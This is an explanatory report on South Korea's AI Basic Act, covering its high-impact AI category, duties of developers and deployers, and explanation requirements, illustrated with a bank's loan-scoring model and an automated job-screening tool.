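# South Korea's AI Basic Act: high-impact systems, explanations and frontier models

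## The AI Basic Act and its basic terms

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 22 January 2026. It supports the country's AI industry and imposes duties on companies that supply certain kinds of AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers and enforces it. English translations call it either a "basic act" or a "framework act". The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, but notes that "basic act" would be more literal. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (Choi) points out that only the European Union had enacted a comprehensive AI law earlier. According to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review study of the Act, Korea was the first to put such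 a law fully into effect.

### Promotion and duties

The official English translation, which names the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) as the responsible body, runs to 46 articles. The longest chapter, with 17 of them, promotes the industry: it covers technical standards, training data, help for small firms and start-ups, data centres and regional AI clusters. Seven more provide for a national AI plan and for public bodies such as a presidential council and the AI Safety Institute. The duties on companies sit in just six articles:

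- Article 31: telling users that a product runs on AI, and labelling AI output
- Article 32: safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computation
- Article 33: checking whether a system counts as high-impact AI
- Article 34: risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight and record-keeping for high-impact AI
- Article 35: assessing the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights, which companies need only "endeavor" to do
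- Article 36: a domestic representative for large foreign companies

In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the US technology policy think tank ITIF credits South Korea as the first country to combine strategy, industrial policy and regulation in a single statute. It also warns that the regulatory part could weaken the other two.

Later amendments have mostly added to the Act's provisions for promoting AI. The official translation lists two amending acts, No. 21065 of 1 October 2025 and No. 21311 of 20 January 2026. Since MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) treats No. 21311 as the first amendment, No. 21065 probably made only a consequential change through another law. No. 21311 merged nine bills. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, it renamed the presidential council, defined "training data" and gave AI research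 institutes a legal basis. The one change to the duties that DLA Piper lists is that an impact assessment under Article 35 must now take account of people who have difficulty using AI. MSIT's draft rules of May 2026 extended that group to jobseekers and farmers, among others, according to Shin & Kim's summary, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### The three regulated groups

The Act defines AI broadly, as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. Its promotional articles apply to all AI in this sense, but its duties, except the duty to appoint a domestic representative, apply only to three narrower groups of AI.

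High-impact AI means AI systems that both operate in an area listed in the Act, such as loan assessment or medical devices, and may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, as AI that creates text, sounds, images, videos or other outputs by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The third group consists of AI systems whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, reaches a threshold. Legislators wanted to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and training compute is a rough but measurable proxy for capability.

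The groups overlap. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, gives the example of a company that builds its own generative AI and offers loan screening with it, and so has to meet the duties for both generative and high-impact AI. A spam filter normally falls into none of the groups, so none of these duties apply to it. Unlike EU law, the Act does not ban any use of AI outright. The Act does not cover AI that serves only national defence or security, and the presidential council now wants a separate law for that field, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

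### Four layers of rules

Much of the detail is outside the Act. The Enforcement Decree ranks directly below the Act. It is a presidential decree that took effect on the same day and binds companies just as the Act does. The next level is Notices (*gosi*), which are MSIT rules on how to meet a duty, followed by Guidelines, which give criteria and worked examples.

How binding a Notice is depends on the article that authorizes it. For the largest models, Article 32 has the minister determine the specific methods of implementation. For high-impact AI, Article 34(2) has the minister publish the details of the required measures but says only that the minister "may recommend" that companies comply. A company therefore does not break the law merely by departing from the Notice on high-impact AI, but it must still satisfy Article 34(1) and the decree.

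In January 2026, MSIT published five non-binding Guidelines on identifying high-impact AI, the duties that follow, impact assessment, transparency and safety. The decree is binding because the Act delegates matters to it, although Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes both the decree and the Guidelines as interpretive. The Guidelines still matter in practice because MSIT also decides whom to investigate, so a company that follows them faces little risk of action from the ministry. Park stresses that they do not bind the courts, so following them does not guarantee the same protection in a lawsuit.

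The duty to explain appears in all four layers. Article 34 requires an explanation plan for high-impact AI, and the decree requires the company to publish the plan's main points on its website or at its premises. MSIT's draft Notice divided the work of explaining into preparing the grounds for results, managing information about training data, and running the plan. The Guideline assigns the first two tasks to the company that built the AI and the last to the company that supplies it to customers.

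### Developer, deployer, user, affected person

The Act places its duties on the "AI business operator", which can be a developer or a deployer. A developer builds and provides AI, and a deployer uses that AI to offer products or services. A user is a person or company that receives such a product or service. In the English definition given by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, an affected person is someone whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service. This can include people who have never used it.

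Park's hiring example includes all four roles. A software company builds a program that scores job applications. A reseller licenses it to a retailer, the retailer uses it to choose staff, and a woman applies for a job there. Under MSIT's reading, the software company is the developer (and also a deployer if it sells to customers itself), the reseller is a deployer, the retailer is a user, and the applicant is an affected person.

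Although the retailer decides whom to hire, it is a user and so has none of the duties in Articles 31 to 36. Readers who know EU law may find this confusing, because EU law would call the retailer a "deployer".

MSIT reached this result in its Guideline on identifying high-impact AI. The definition of a deployer mentions both "using" AI and "providing" AI products or services, and the ministry emphasizes providing. A company that uses AI internally for its own business provides no AI service. Park thinks a court could well disagree, because a reseller hardly "uses" the program while a hiring company plainly does. Park adds that legislators modeled the Act on the EU law, so they presumably meant to cover employers. Both readings have some support in the wording. MSIT's reading explains why the Act mentions products and services, but it imposes no duties on the party with the most control over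 the decision.

Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) names Naver and OpenAI as developers and Wrtn, a Korean firm that runs a writing service on AI models, as a deployer. Someone who merely uses AI output in their own content is a user.

The classification also determines whom the duties protect. Companies must notify users and draw up plans to protect them, so in the hiring example the law mainly protects the retailer. By Park's count, impact assessment is the only regulatory provision that protects affected persons, although MSIT's Guidelines recommend considering them elsewhere too. In an interview with 김 in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean civil society group, similarly says the Act's biggest fault is that it exempts the hospitals and companies that use AI. Park and Chang make similar criticisms even though Park wants lighter and more sector-specific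 rules, while the civic groups pressed for a stricter law on the European model.

The government has accepted part of the criticism. In its AI Action Plan, the presidential council tells MSIT to prepare an amendment under which the Act would protect the affected person rather than the user and divide duties more clearly along the supply chain. Members of the National Assembly filed nine amendment bills of their own in the six weeks to 3 August 2026, all still pending at that point (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would split the labelling duty between developers and deployers. In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, complained that it was still unclear who carries which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

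### What it means to explain an AI decision

Explaining an AI decision means telling a person why the system produced this result in their case. Suppose the retailer's program gives the applicant 54 points and the retailer interviews only people with 60 or more. An explanation would include which facts in her application lowered her score and roughly how much each one counted. It might also include what would have changed the outcome, such as another year of sales experience.

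A description of the system, by contrast, would be the same for every applicant. It might state that the program scores work history, qualifications and test answers, and that the developer trained it on several years of past applications. This helps a buyer or a regulator judge the program as a whole, but it cannot show that the program misread one woman's employment dates.

Article 34 contains elements of both. The explanation plan has to cover the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. The overview is a general description. Explaining the final results is closer to explaining an individual case, but the company has to do so only as far as is technically feasible. That limit matters because many modern systems contain no readable list of rules. Their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and working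 out which facts drove a particular result requires separate methods that give approximate answers.

The most useful kind of explanation also depends on the setting. Park distinguishes AI that affects rights, where people need to know the criteria for the decision, from AI that affects safety, where test procedures, safety standards and incident logs are more informative. For example, the operator of a water plant may badly need an incident log that would be of little use to a rejected applicant.

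Article 3(2), a general provision, states that affected persons should be able to obtain a clear explanation of the criteria and principles behind an AI result, within technical and reasonable limits. DLA Piper calls this a right to explanation, but the article is headed "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities", and DLA Piper's list of breaches that can lead to an investigation or a fine does not include it.

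### How the Act came about

MSIT began work on an AI law after the government's National AI Strategy of December 2019. Members of the 2020–2024 National Assembly proposed eleven bills, and a subcommittee approved a merged text in February 2023. That text included the principle "allow first, regulate later", which civic groups attacked and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting. The bill lapsed at the end of the Assembly's term.

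The next Assembly started again with 19 bills. Shin & Kim count five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The science and ICT committee unanimously approved a merged bill on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, during the turmoil that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The chairman of the judiciary committee had urged members to pass the bill first and fix any gaps by amendment.

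During the merger, legislators replaced the EU's term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI". Park traces the new term to Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That act was part of a bill that lapsed when the Canadian parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the Korean vote.

Accounts differ on why Korea followed the EU when the United States, Japan and Britain preferred rules for particular sectors. Park attributes much of the decision to MSIT's interests. The part of MSIT responsible for AI policy descends from the old telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its authority from the post to the internet. A law covering every industry strengthened MSIT's position against other ministries. MSIT also wanted the law quickly, and combining promotion and regulation in one bill gave supporters of each a reason to vote for it. Park reports that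 officials informally implied they cared mainly about promotion and accepted the duties to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers.

Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who proposed the term "high-impact AI", gave different reasons in Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee wanted a law between Europe's and America's, and chose "impact" over "risk" to protect people whom AI affects even though they don't use it. Lee's example was a celebrity whose voice a company had used to train a voice model. When civic groups asked for some uses to be banned, Lee answered that a law cannot regulate imagination and that a framework should leave room for specific laws later.

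Park was a participant in these events, having advised MSIT against copying the EU in 2021 and later worked on the amendment plans, and the claims about officials' motives rest partly on informal remarks. The public record does confirm the hurry, since successive ministers pressed the Assembly in 2024 to pass the bill soon. Lee's reasons need not conflict with Park's account, because a ministry and a lawmaker can support the same bill for different reasons. However, Lee's aim of protecting affected persons shaped the Act's definitions and principles far more than the duties in Articles 31 to 36.

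## Which systems count as high-impact, shown on a bank's loan scoring

Suppose a bank uses AI to score applicants for personal loans. Its model uses each applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely they are to default. The bank converts the estimate into a score from 0 to 1,000 and lends to people who reach 600. The system is high-impact AI if lending is one of the areas in the Act's list and the system may significantly affect someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Even then, the duties apply to the bank only if it is an AI business operator, which is not obvious.

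### The listed areas

Article 2 contains ten areas. Shortened from CSET's translation, they are:

1. energy supply
2. the production of drinking water
3. systems for providing and using health care
4. the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones
5. the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities
6. the analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
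7. judgments or evaluations that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
8. the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
9. decisions by government and public institutions that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a public service or collecting charges for it
10. the assessment of pupils in preschool, primary and secondary education

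An eleventh item lets the government add by decree other areas where AI significantly affects life, physical safety or basic rights, so the category can grow without a vote in the National Assembly. The government does not seem to have used this power. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release that summarizes the draft decree, lists no additional areas. In 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column from August 2026, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo of the firm Hwawoo still counts ten areas.

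Item 7 names loan assessment, so the bank passes the first step. However, the item covers effects on "an individual", and a loan to a large company probably falls outside it. Small businesses are harder to classify. In April 2026 the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, announced an AI credit rating model for small firms and the self-employed that is meant to take account of their growth potential (*An AI-based Credit Rating Framework Focused on the Needs of Small Businesses*, 2026). A self-employed baker borrows in her own name, so item 7 very likely protects her. If she has set up a company and the company borrows, the bank can argue that it evaluated a business, not an individual.

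The relevant area depends on what a company uses the AI for, regardless of its industry. Lee Geun-woo gives the example of a car-parts manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI, a use that falls under item 7. The same rule limits which systems a bank has to examine. For example, software that predicts when its cash machines will need repair is in none of the ten areas.

### Whether the impact is significant

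A system in a listed area is high-impact only if it could also have a significant effect. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), the draft decree has the assessor consider the area of use, how the risks affect fundamental rights, how severe and frequent those risks are, and features particular to the area. MSIT planned to settle the criteria for each sector with the ministry or regulator in charge of it. For banks, that would be the Financial Services Commission.

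MSIT's Guideline provides some method for applying these factors. The ministry issued it on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version a week later (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*, 2026). Its approach already appeared in the September 2025 draft. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (Bae, Kim & Lee, 2025) reports that, under the draft, companies were to start from the system's purpose, functions and context, then weigh the nature of the rights at stake and how much the AI raises the risk to them. The draft recommended using indicators to measure risk but warned against relying on them entirely. Companies could also consider a system's benefits and its social acceptability.

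Most of these factors suggest that the bank's loan scoring is high-impact. A refusal may prevent someone from renting a home or keeping a business open. If the model misjudges people with irregular incomes, it repeats the error for all of them at every branch. The size of the loan also matters, because losing a mortgage is worse than losing a small overdraft. Since the factors include benefits, the bank could show, for instance, that the model approves many people with no credit history whom its staff used to turn away. That is a real advantage, but it does not make a mistaken refusal less serious for the applicant.

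The wording of Article 2 creates a further difficulty because it requires significance twice. Item 7 covers only judgments with a significant impact on someone's rights and obligations, and the general definition also requires a significant impact. MSIT's Guideline treats the two as separate conditions, so a bank may still argue that a particular use, such as setting a small overdraft limit, is too minor to count. The wording could also be read to mean that legislators regarded loan assessment as significant by nature, in which case the second condition would add little.

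Korean lawyers have criticized this vagueness. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, that people can reach different answers on significance depending on their point of view. Because the answer determines who has duties at all, Sun wants it set out in the Act or a binding decree instead of a ministry Notice. The government is instead revising the Guideline, which has less legal force, to make the criteria more specific. It hopes to publish the new version in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to 서울신문 (2026), *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*. The new version may arrive after the grace period for fines ends, which could happen as early as January 2027.

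### Different uses of the same model

The clearest case of a high-impact system is a model that decides alone. If the bank's computer rejects everyone who scores below 600 and no employee looks at the application, the system operates in a listed area and determines the outcome. Since 15 March 2024, the Personal Information Protection Act has also let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations, or demand an explanation of it (Hwawoo's newsletter on the rules for automated decisions, 2024). Those rights apply whether or not the system is high-impact AI.

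In practice, an employee will often be involved in the loan decision. The financial regulator updated its AI guideline for the sector on 18 June 2026 (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies*, 2026). According to Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026), the guideline calls for staff to make the final decisions and take responsibility for them. If a loan officer sees the score and then decides, is the system still high-impact?

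Whether a bank's loan scoring counts as high-impact depends on what the loan officer does with the score. MSIT's Guideline takes account of how much people actually intervene, and Lee Geun-woo gives an example from hiring. A program that corrects spelling in a CV only assists the recruiter, while one that ranks candidates in effect decides who is rejected. If the recruiter copies the ranking, their formal approval will hardly make the program's impact insignificant. Lee adds that a screen with only an approval button can count against the company, because it leaves a record that the human review was a formality.

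Between these extremes the answer is open. The lawyer Kang Ji-won told a policy forum in November 2026 that a company has to establish how much the AI's assessment influenced the result, and that the criteria for doing so need to be clearer (김 reported the speech). Suppose one bank's officers overturn the model in 2 cases out of 1,000 and another's in 150. The first bank's review looks like a formality. The second bank can reasonably argue that its system isn't high-impact, but the decree gives no figure for deciding whether 150 is enough. Human oversight is itself one of the duties attached to high-impact AI, so a bank that takes it seriously may move its system out of the category and no longer have the other duties, including the duty to explain.

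An insurer might use the model to assess its customers. Item 7 introduces hiring and loans with "such as", so other judgments about individuals can qualify. Lee Geun-woo thinks insurance underwriting, staff appraisals and promotions could. Kang considers it unresolved whether insurance pricing does. The two views are compatible, because underwriting includes deciding whether to insure someone at all, which closely resembles a loan decision, while price is a matter of degree. Still, a premium that a customer cannot pay has the same result as a refusal, and insurers could easily avoid a rule that covered only refusals.

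Share trading is further from the examples in item 7. A trading model evaluates shares, and when a bank trades with its own money, the model doesn't obviously judge any individual's rights. If the bank invests customers' savings, those customers bear the losses. Kang counts automated trading among the services that can heavily affect individuals, but does not propose classifying all such services as high-impact. Kang asks for a law that specifies the tasks it covers, so that companies can predict whether their systems count as high-impact. Meanwhile, Kang said, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact AI.

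| How a company uses the model | Is the area listed? | Is the impact significant? |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses personal loans with no human review | Yes, by name | Very probably |
| An officer sees the score and decides | Yes, by name | Depends on how far the officer relies on it |
| An insurer accepts or rejects customers with it | Probably | Probably, if it determines the result |
| An insurer sets premiums with it | Disputed | Disputed |
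| A bank trades its own shares with it | Probably not | Rarely for any one individual |

### Self-review and confirmation

Article 33 requires an operator to check whether its AI is high-impact before offering the AI, or a product or service that uses it. Lee Geun-woo stresses that this check is mandatory. He adds that companies need a written record even when they conclude that the system is not high-impact, which they often overlook. The record should show which areas the company compared the system with and why it considered the impact insignificant. Without this record, the company cannot prove that it carried out a review.

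An operator can ask MSIT to confirm whether its system is high-impact, using an online form that opened when the Act took effect. MSIT instructs operators to complete the self-review first and apply only if they are still unsure. The bank would submit documents including a description of its lending service and an overview of the training data. Article 33 allows the minister to set up an expert committee and take its advice where necessary. Under the draft decree, MSIT normally has 30 days to reply and can extend that once by another 30, but must give the company its reasons and the length of the extension in writing. A bank should therefore allow about two months before launch. In the meantime, it can get free advice from MSIT's support desk, but the desk does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

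Only an operator can ask MSIT to confirm whether a model is high-impact, so an applicant whom the bank has refused cannot request this, although that person may have the strongest interest in the answer.

There seems to be no public count of the confirmation requests that companies made in 2026, or of MSIT's decisions. The nearest figures are for the support desk, which had received 461 online enquiries by late September, according to 조. Of these, 117 were about high-impact status, second only to the 212 about transparency. Enquiries are not formal requests, and a company can make several, so the figures show that companies are uncertain but not how often they went on to request confirmation. For a bank, the lack of published decisions matters more than the lack of a count, because a few anonymized rulings on loan scoring would settle the position of the officer who sees the score better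 than another list of factors would.

The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that handles the high-impact scheme, has assigned eight employees to it, all of whom also have other jobs. The lawmaker Kim Sun-min obtained these figures for a parliamentary audit in October 2026, as 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*. The agency's plan put the share of this work at about 30 per cent. If that means 30 per cent of each employee's time, the team amounts to fewer than three full-time posts for ten areas, which include nuclear plants and nursery schools. NIA's president accepted that staffing had been inadequate and said the agency would consider adding people.

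### A bank that builds its own model

So far we have assumed that the bank is an AI business operator. Kang pointed out that a bank could dispute this if it built the model itself. It is doubtful whether such a bank counts as a developer, because it provides customers with loans and keeps the model in-house. It is also unclear whether it counts as a deployer, because nobody supplied it with the model. The bank could conclude that it is neither and has no duties under the Act, even though its model decides who gets a loan. It might then not even tell applicants that AI is involved. Kang objects that people who do not know this can hardly contest the result or seek redress.

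Kang warned that companies could read the Act as exempting in-house AI, though Kang did not claim that it does, and proposed a clearer definition of who counts as an operator. The gap would give a bank that wanted to avoid the Act a reason to build its scoring model in-house, since possibly nobody would then have duties under the Act. If the bank bought the same model, the vendor would have duties as a developer, whether or not the bank had any.

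The bank's argument looks weaker for lending than for hiring, although a bank's lawyers could still credibly make it. It draws support from MSIT's view that the retailer in the hiring example is merely a user. But unlike the retailer's job applicants, loan applicants are customers, and the scoring is part of the service they came for. It would also be strange for the Act to name loan assessment and then leave out lenders that use their own models. In addition, the draft decree exempts operators from notifying users when AI serves only internal business purposes, an exception that would be unnecessary if internal AI were outside the Act altogether. A bank that accepts the argument will not carry out the self-review either, since Article 33 applies only to operators.

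The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large companies, sent MSIT 19 requests in October 2026, starting with in-house AI. *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026) reports FKI's complaint that the Act has no clear rule on whether companies have duties for AI they build for their own employees. FKI wants MSIT to treat such AI separately from commercial services unless it is high-impact.

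This condition makes the positions of FKI and Kang compatible. FKI wants to exempt the AI that summarizes a bank's internal meetings, while Kang wants to keep regulating the AI that scores its borrowers. A rule that imposes duties on in-house AI only when it is high-impact would satisfy both. It would also make even more depend on the test of significance, which is the part that companies understand least.

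FKI also asks the ministry to count AI shared within a corporate group as internal use if the group meets security and management requirements. Many Korean companies belong to groups whose members are separate legal entities, so a holding company that builds AI for its subsidiaries may be "providing" it to others. The proposed rule is reasonable for an office assistant, but a financial group that builds one scoring model for its bank, card company and insurer could use it to argue again that no one provides any AI, unless the exception for high-impact AI clearly covers shared use too.

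FKI also raises the case of a company that changes an AI system's purpose. If a bank uses a general office assistant to grade loan applications, FKI thinks the bank should be responsible for managing the risk, because the assistant's developer neither chose that use nor controls it. CCIA (2025), a US trade association for technology companies, makes a related complaint that the draft decree's term "AI business operator" is too broad and inconsistently applied. It wants separate duties for those who build AI and those who integrate it into services for end users, and would reserve the word "user" for the end user. These distinctions would suit a bank that buys its model, since the bank would be the deployer and the borrower would be the user. A bank that builds its own model would still need a rule under which it can be both developer and deployer.

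### Proposals to narrow or widen the category

ITIF objects to the Act's definition of an "AI system", which a system must meet before it can count as high-impact. The Act defines the term as an AI-based system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions with varying autonomy and adaptability. The think tank considers this too broad because much ordinary software makes predictions. It adds that "AI-based", "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning, and that a definition based on such general functions could cover statistical models in spreadsheets today and need repeated amendment later. It proposes covering only systems that use machine learning and whose parameters, the numbers that determine their output, are unknown to the provider or user.

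Banks are a good test of this proposal because they scored borrowers long before machine learning was common. A traditional scorecard might award 40 points for a steady job and deduct 25 for a missed payment. ITIF's wording would exclude it because anyone at the bank can read the points. It is unclear whether the Act includes it, and ITIF is right that the Act is vague. 조 notes similar calls in Korea to define AI systems before debating which ones are high-impact.

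The complaint about breadth is less convincing for high-impact AI. A spreadsheet that forecasts ice-cream sales is in no listed area, so it remains free of these duties however broadly one defines AI. An applicant wrongly refused by a scorecard is no better off than one wrongly refused by a neural network, although the scorecard's mistake is easier to find. ITIF's wording would also need a definition of "unknown", because a developer can print out every number in a machine-learning model and still not know what each one does.

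ITIF would go further and replace the self-review and the duties that follow from it. Each ministry would set measurable results for AI in its sector, and the national standards institute would design tests of whether systems achieve them. Instead of documenting its procedures, a bank might then have to stay below a maximum error rate for each group of applicants. Regulators would learn more about how well a model works, but someone would still have to decide which systems to evaluate, which is what the two-step test is meant to settle.

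FKI's proposal for narrowing the category is more modest. MSIT's Guideline excludes AI that serves as a research tool, but drug companies cannot tell whether the exclusion covers software that searches for new drug candidates or predicts toxicity. The federation wants the Guideline to list such uses, up to the preclinical stage, as examples of AI that is not high-impact. It also wants a single office where companies can get the views of both the health ministry and the drug regulator. Banks would benefit from a similar office, because they answer to both MSIT and the Financial Services Commission.

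Others think the category demands too little. In *A Constitutional Analysis of Fundamental Rights in Relation to High-Impact Artificial Intelligence*, Baek Soowon, a legal scholar at Yongin University, argues that by replacing the EU's "risk" with "impact", the legislators weakened regulation and relied on impact assessments and companies' own sense of responsibility. These are weak controls for systems that can affect dignity, equality, the choice of an occupation, due process and control over one's personal data. Baek recommends a more precise definition and enforceable rights to an explanation and to object.

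Lee Hae-min proposed the term "high-impact" to extend protection, and the term probably explains little of the weakness that Baek describes. Bae, Kim & Lee translate the definition as covering systems likely to have a significant impact on people's rights or to "pose risks to" them, so it still includes risk. If the Act called a bank's loan-scoring model "high-risk" instead, the bank would have the same duties and rejected applicants would still lack the same remedies. Baek's criticism of the remedies is the stronger part of the argument and would apply under either name.

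Item 7 mentions hiring, and a 2026 bill would widen the high-impact category to include AI used to manage people after they are hired. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers want to add AI that significantly influences decisions on job assignment, task allocation and personnel management, according to 안. The bill covers employees and people who provide labour without being employees, which could include delivery riders who receive their orders from an app. Its sponsors cite excessive control over workers and risks to job security.

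If Lee Geun-woo is right that item 7 already extends to appraisals and promotions, part of the bill only confirms existing law. That would still be useful, because Kang regards personnel decisions other than hiring as an open question. Covering the allocation of tasks would be a larger change. Over a month, thousands of decisions about which restaurant to send a rider to determine what the rider earns, but each is trivial on its own, and a company could easily call its impact insignificant. The bill was still before the Assembly in August 2026. Unless it also changes the definition of an operator, a delivery company that assigns orders with software it wrote itself could use the same defence as the bank.

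## What must be explained, shown on a rejected job applicant

A retailer buys a screening tool from a software company. The tool rates every applicant from 0 to 100 on work experience, a written test and a recorded interview. It combines the ratings into one score and rejects everyone below 60, without any employee looking at their applications. A woman applies for a sales job, scores 51 and receives a rejection email. According to Park, MSIT's Guideline treats fully automated hiring as high-impact AI, so the duty to explain very probably applies to this tool. It is less clear whether anyone has to explain the rejection to her.

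### What the Act promises

Article 3(2) comes closest to what the applicant wants. It sets out the principle that affected persons should get a clear explanation of the criteria behind an AI result, and she is an affected person because she lost a chance at a job due to her score. But the criteria are the same for every applicant, and the principle does not expressly cover the reasons for her own result. It also does not specify who must give the explanation.

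NYCU presents the specific duties later in the Act as the means to achieve this principle. The relevant duty here is Article 34's requirement for a plan to explain results, main criteria and training data.

Article 34 requires a company to have a plan for providing explanations and to carry it out. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as a duty to provide a "meaningful explanation" of outcomes, criteria and training data, which makes it sound more personal than it is. A software company could meet the requirement to have a plan with one that explains individual results only to its business customers. But if the company promises explanations to job applicants in its plan, it can't ignore their requests.

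Translations differ on what the phrase "to the extent technically feasible" limits. In the one that Park reproduces, it comes directly after the final results. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* puts it at the end of the list, where it seems to cover the criteria and training data as well. The difference matters mainly for the criteria, because a company can always describe its training data in outline. If the phrase limits only the final results, a company whose model has no readable rules must still work out and disclose what the model mainly relies on.

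### What the company publishes and keeps

The Ministry of Science and ICT's summary of the draft Enforcement Decree lists the key components of an explanation plan as the procedure for giving explanations and the main items the company can explain. According to Shin & Kim, the rules in force allow the company to leave trade secrets out of what it posts on its website or at its premises, but require it to include the name and contact details of the people who supervise the AI. These contact details may be the most useful part of the posting for a rejected applicant, since they give her someone to write to.

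For the retailer's tool, the page might state that the score combines experience, a test and an interview, that experience counts most, and that the company trained the tool on 200,000 past applications. It would probably omit the exact weights. Korean law protects information as a trade secret if its owner keeps it secret and it has independent economic value and isn't publicly known. A scoring formula can easily meet those conditions. The procedure for requesting an explanation can hardly be a trade secret, so the company should always be able to publish it.

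However, the page is on the software company's website, and the applicant dealt with the retailer. She may not know which company made the tool, or even that one was used, because the Act's duty to give notice of AI is also owed to users, and she is not one.

The company must keep documents on its measures for five years. According to the ministry's summary, these cover risk management, the explanation plan, user protection and human supervision. The list doesn't include an applicant's own ratings. If she complains after two years, the company should still have the explanation plan that applied at the time, but the decree's retention rule doesn't guarantee that anyone has kept the 51 points or the answers behind them.

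MSIT also planned to set out the details in its Notice on high-impact AI. It published a draft for comment in March 2026 but had not adopted it by 29 October, as 박 reports. Companies have therefore had to base their explanation plans on the decree and the non-binding Guideline.

### Who owes the explanation to whom

The software company sells directly to the retailer, so it is both developer and deployer and must do all the explaining. If it sold through a reseller, then under the Guideline the reseller would be responsible for the explanation plan and would have to explain a model that it did not build and may be unable to inspect.

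In either case, the duties end with the retailer, which MSIT counts as a user. The retailer doesn't even have to tell the applicant what the software company tells it.

The applicant does have an argument based on the wording. Article 34 expressly requires plans to protect users but does not specify who should receive the explanations, while Article 3(2) names affected persons as the recipients. A court could read the two together and conclude that an explanation plan must provide for people like her. The presidential council's AI Action Plan seems to rest on a different assumption, since it directs MSIT to subdivide the "users" entitled to protection, explanation and notice according to context. That would hardly be necessary if applicants already had a clear entitlement.

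Park blames the National Assembly for writing "user" where it should have written "affected person", and MSIT for then counting employers as users. As a result, the retailer no longer has to protect applicants, and the software company has to protect the retailer as its customer.

In Park's view, this turned a safety law into something like the regulation of a telephone network. Telephone customers need protection because the network operator has power over them. A software company, often a start-up, has no such power over a large retailer, which can negotiate the terms it needs in a contract. Park compares AI rules with environmental law, which protects everyone a hazardous product may harm, including people who never bought it. The comparison fits hiring well because the person at risk is the applicant, not the buyer of the system. It matters less for a consumer chatbot, whose user is usually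 also the person it affects.

MSIT's reasons mostly concern the burden on business. If every company that screens applicants with AI were an operator, the duties would extend to restaurants and small shops that subscribe to a hiring service. The ministry said its draft decree put promotion ahead of regulation, set the minimum necessary requirements, and tried to avoid duplicating other laws. Park adds that developers and resellers often have no direct contact with the public, so once MSIT had concentrated the duties on them, it was natural to make them protect their own customers. This is a good reason not to make the software company write to every rejected applicant, but a poor reason to exempt the retailer, which has the applicant's email address and chose to reject her.

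The Guideline gives applicants some protection. It distinguishes users whom the AI affects directly from users whom it does not, and the retailer is in the second group because it was not scored. When users are not directly affected, the Guideline recommends designing the user protection plan with affected persons in mind. But this recommendation covers only protection plans, and Park points out that it leaves companies unsure whether to follow the Act's wording or its purpose.

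Civic groups want the applicant to have rights of her own. In a statement the day after the Act took effect, four of them, including the lawyers' group Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. In the interview with 김, Chang Yeo-kyung calls for a right to have the algorithm explained, supported by a duty on companies to document their systems and a power for regulators to investigate. These demands depend on one another, because an applicant cannot check an explanation if no records exist and no authority can ask for them. The digital rights group Jinbonet also lists inadequate rights and remedies for affected people among the main disputes about the Act, in a report on AI in Korea published by APC (2025), an international network of such groups.

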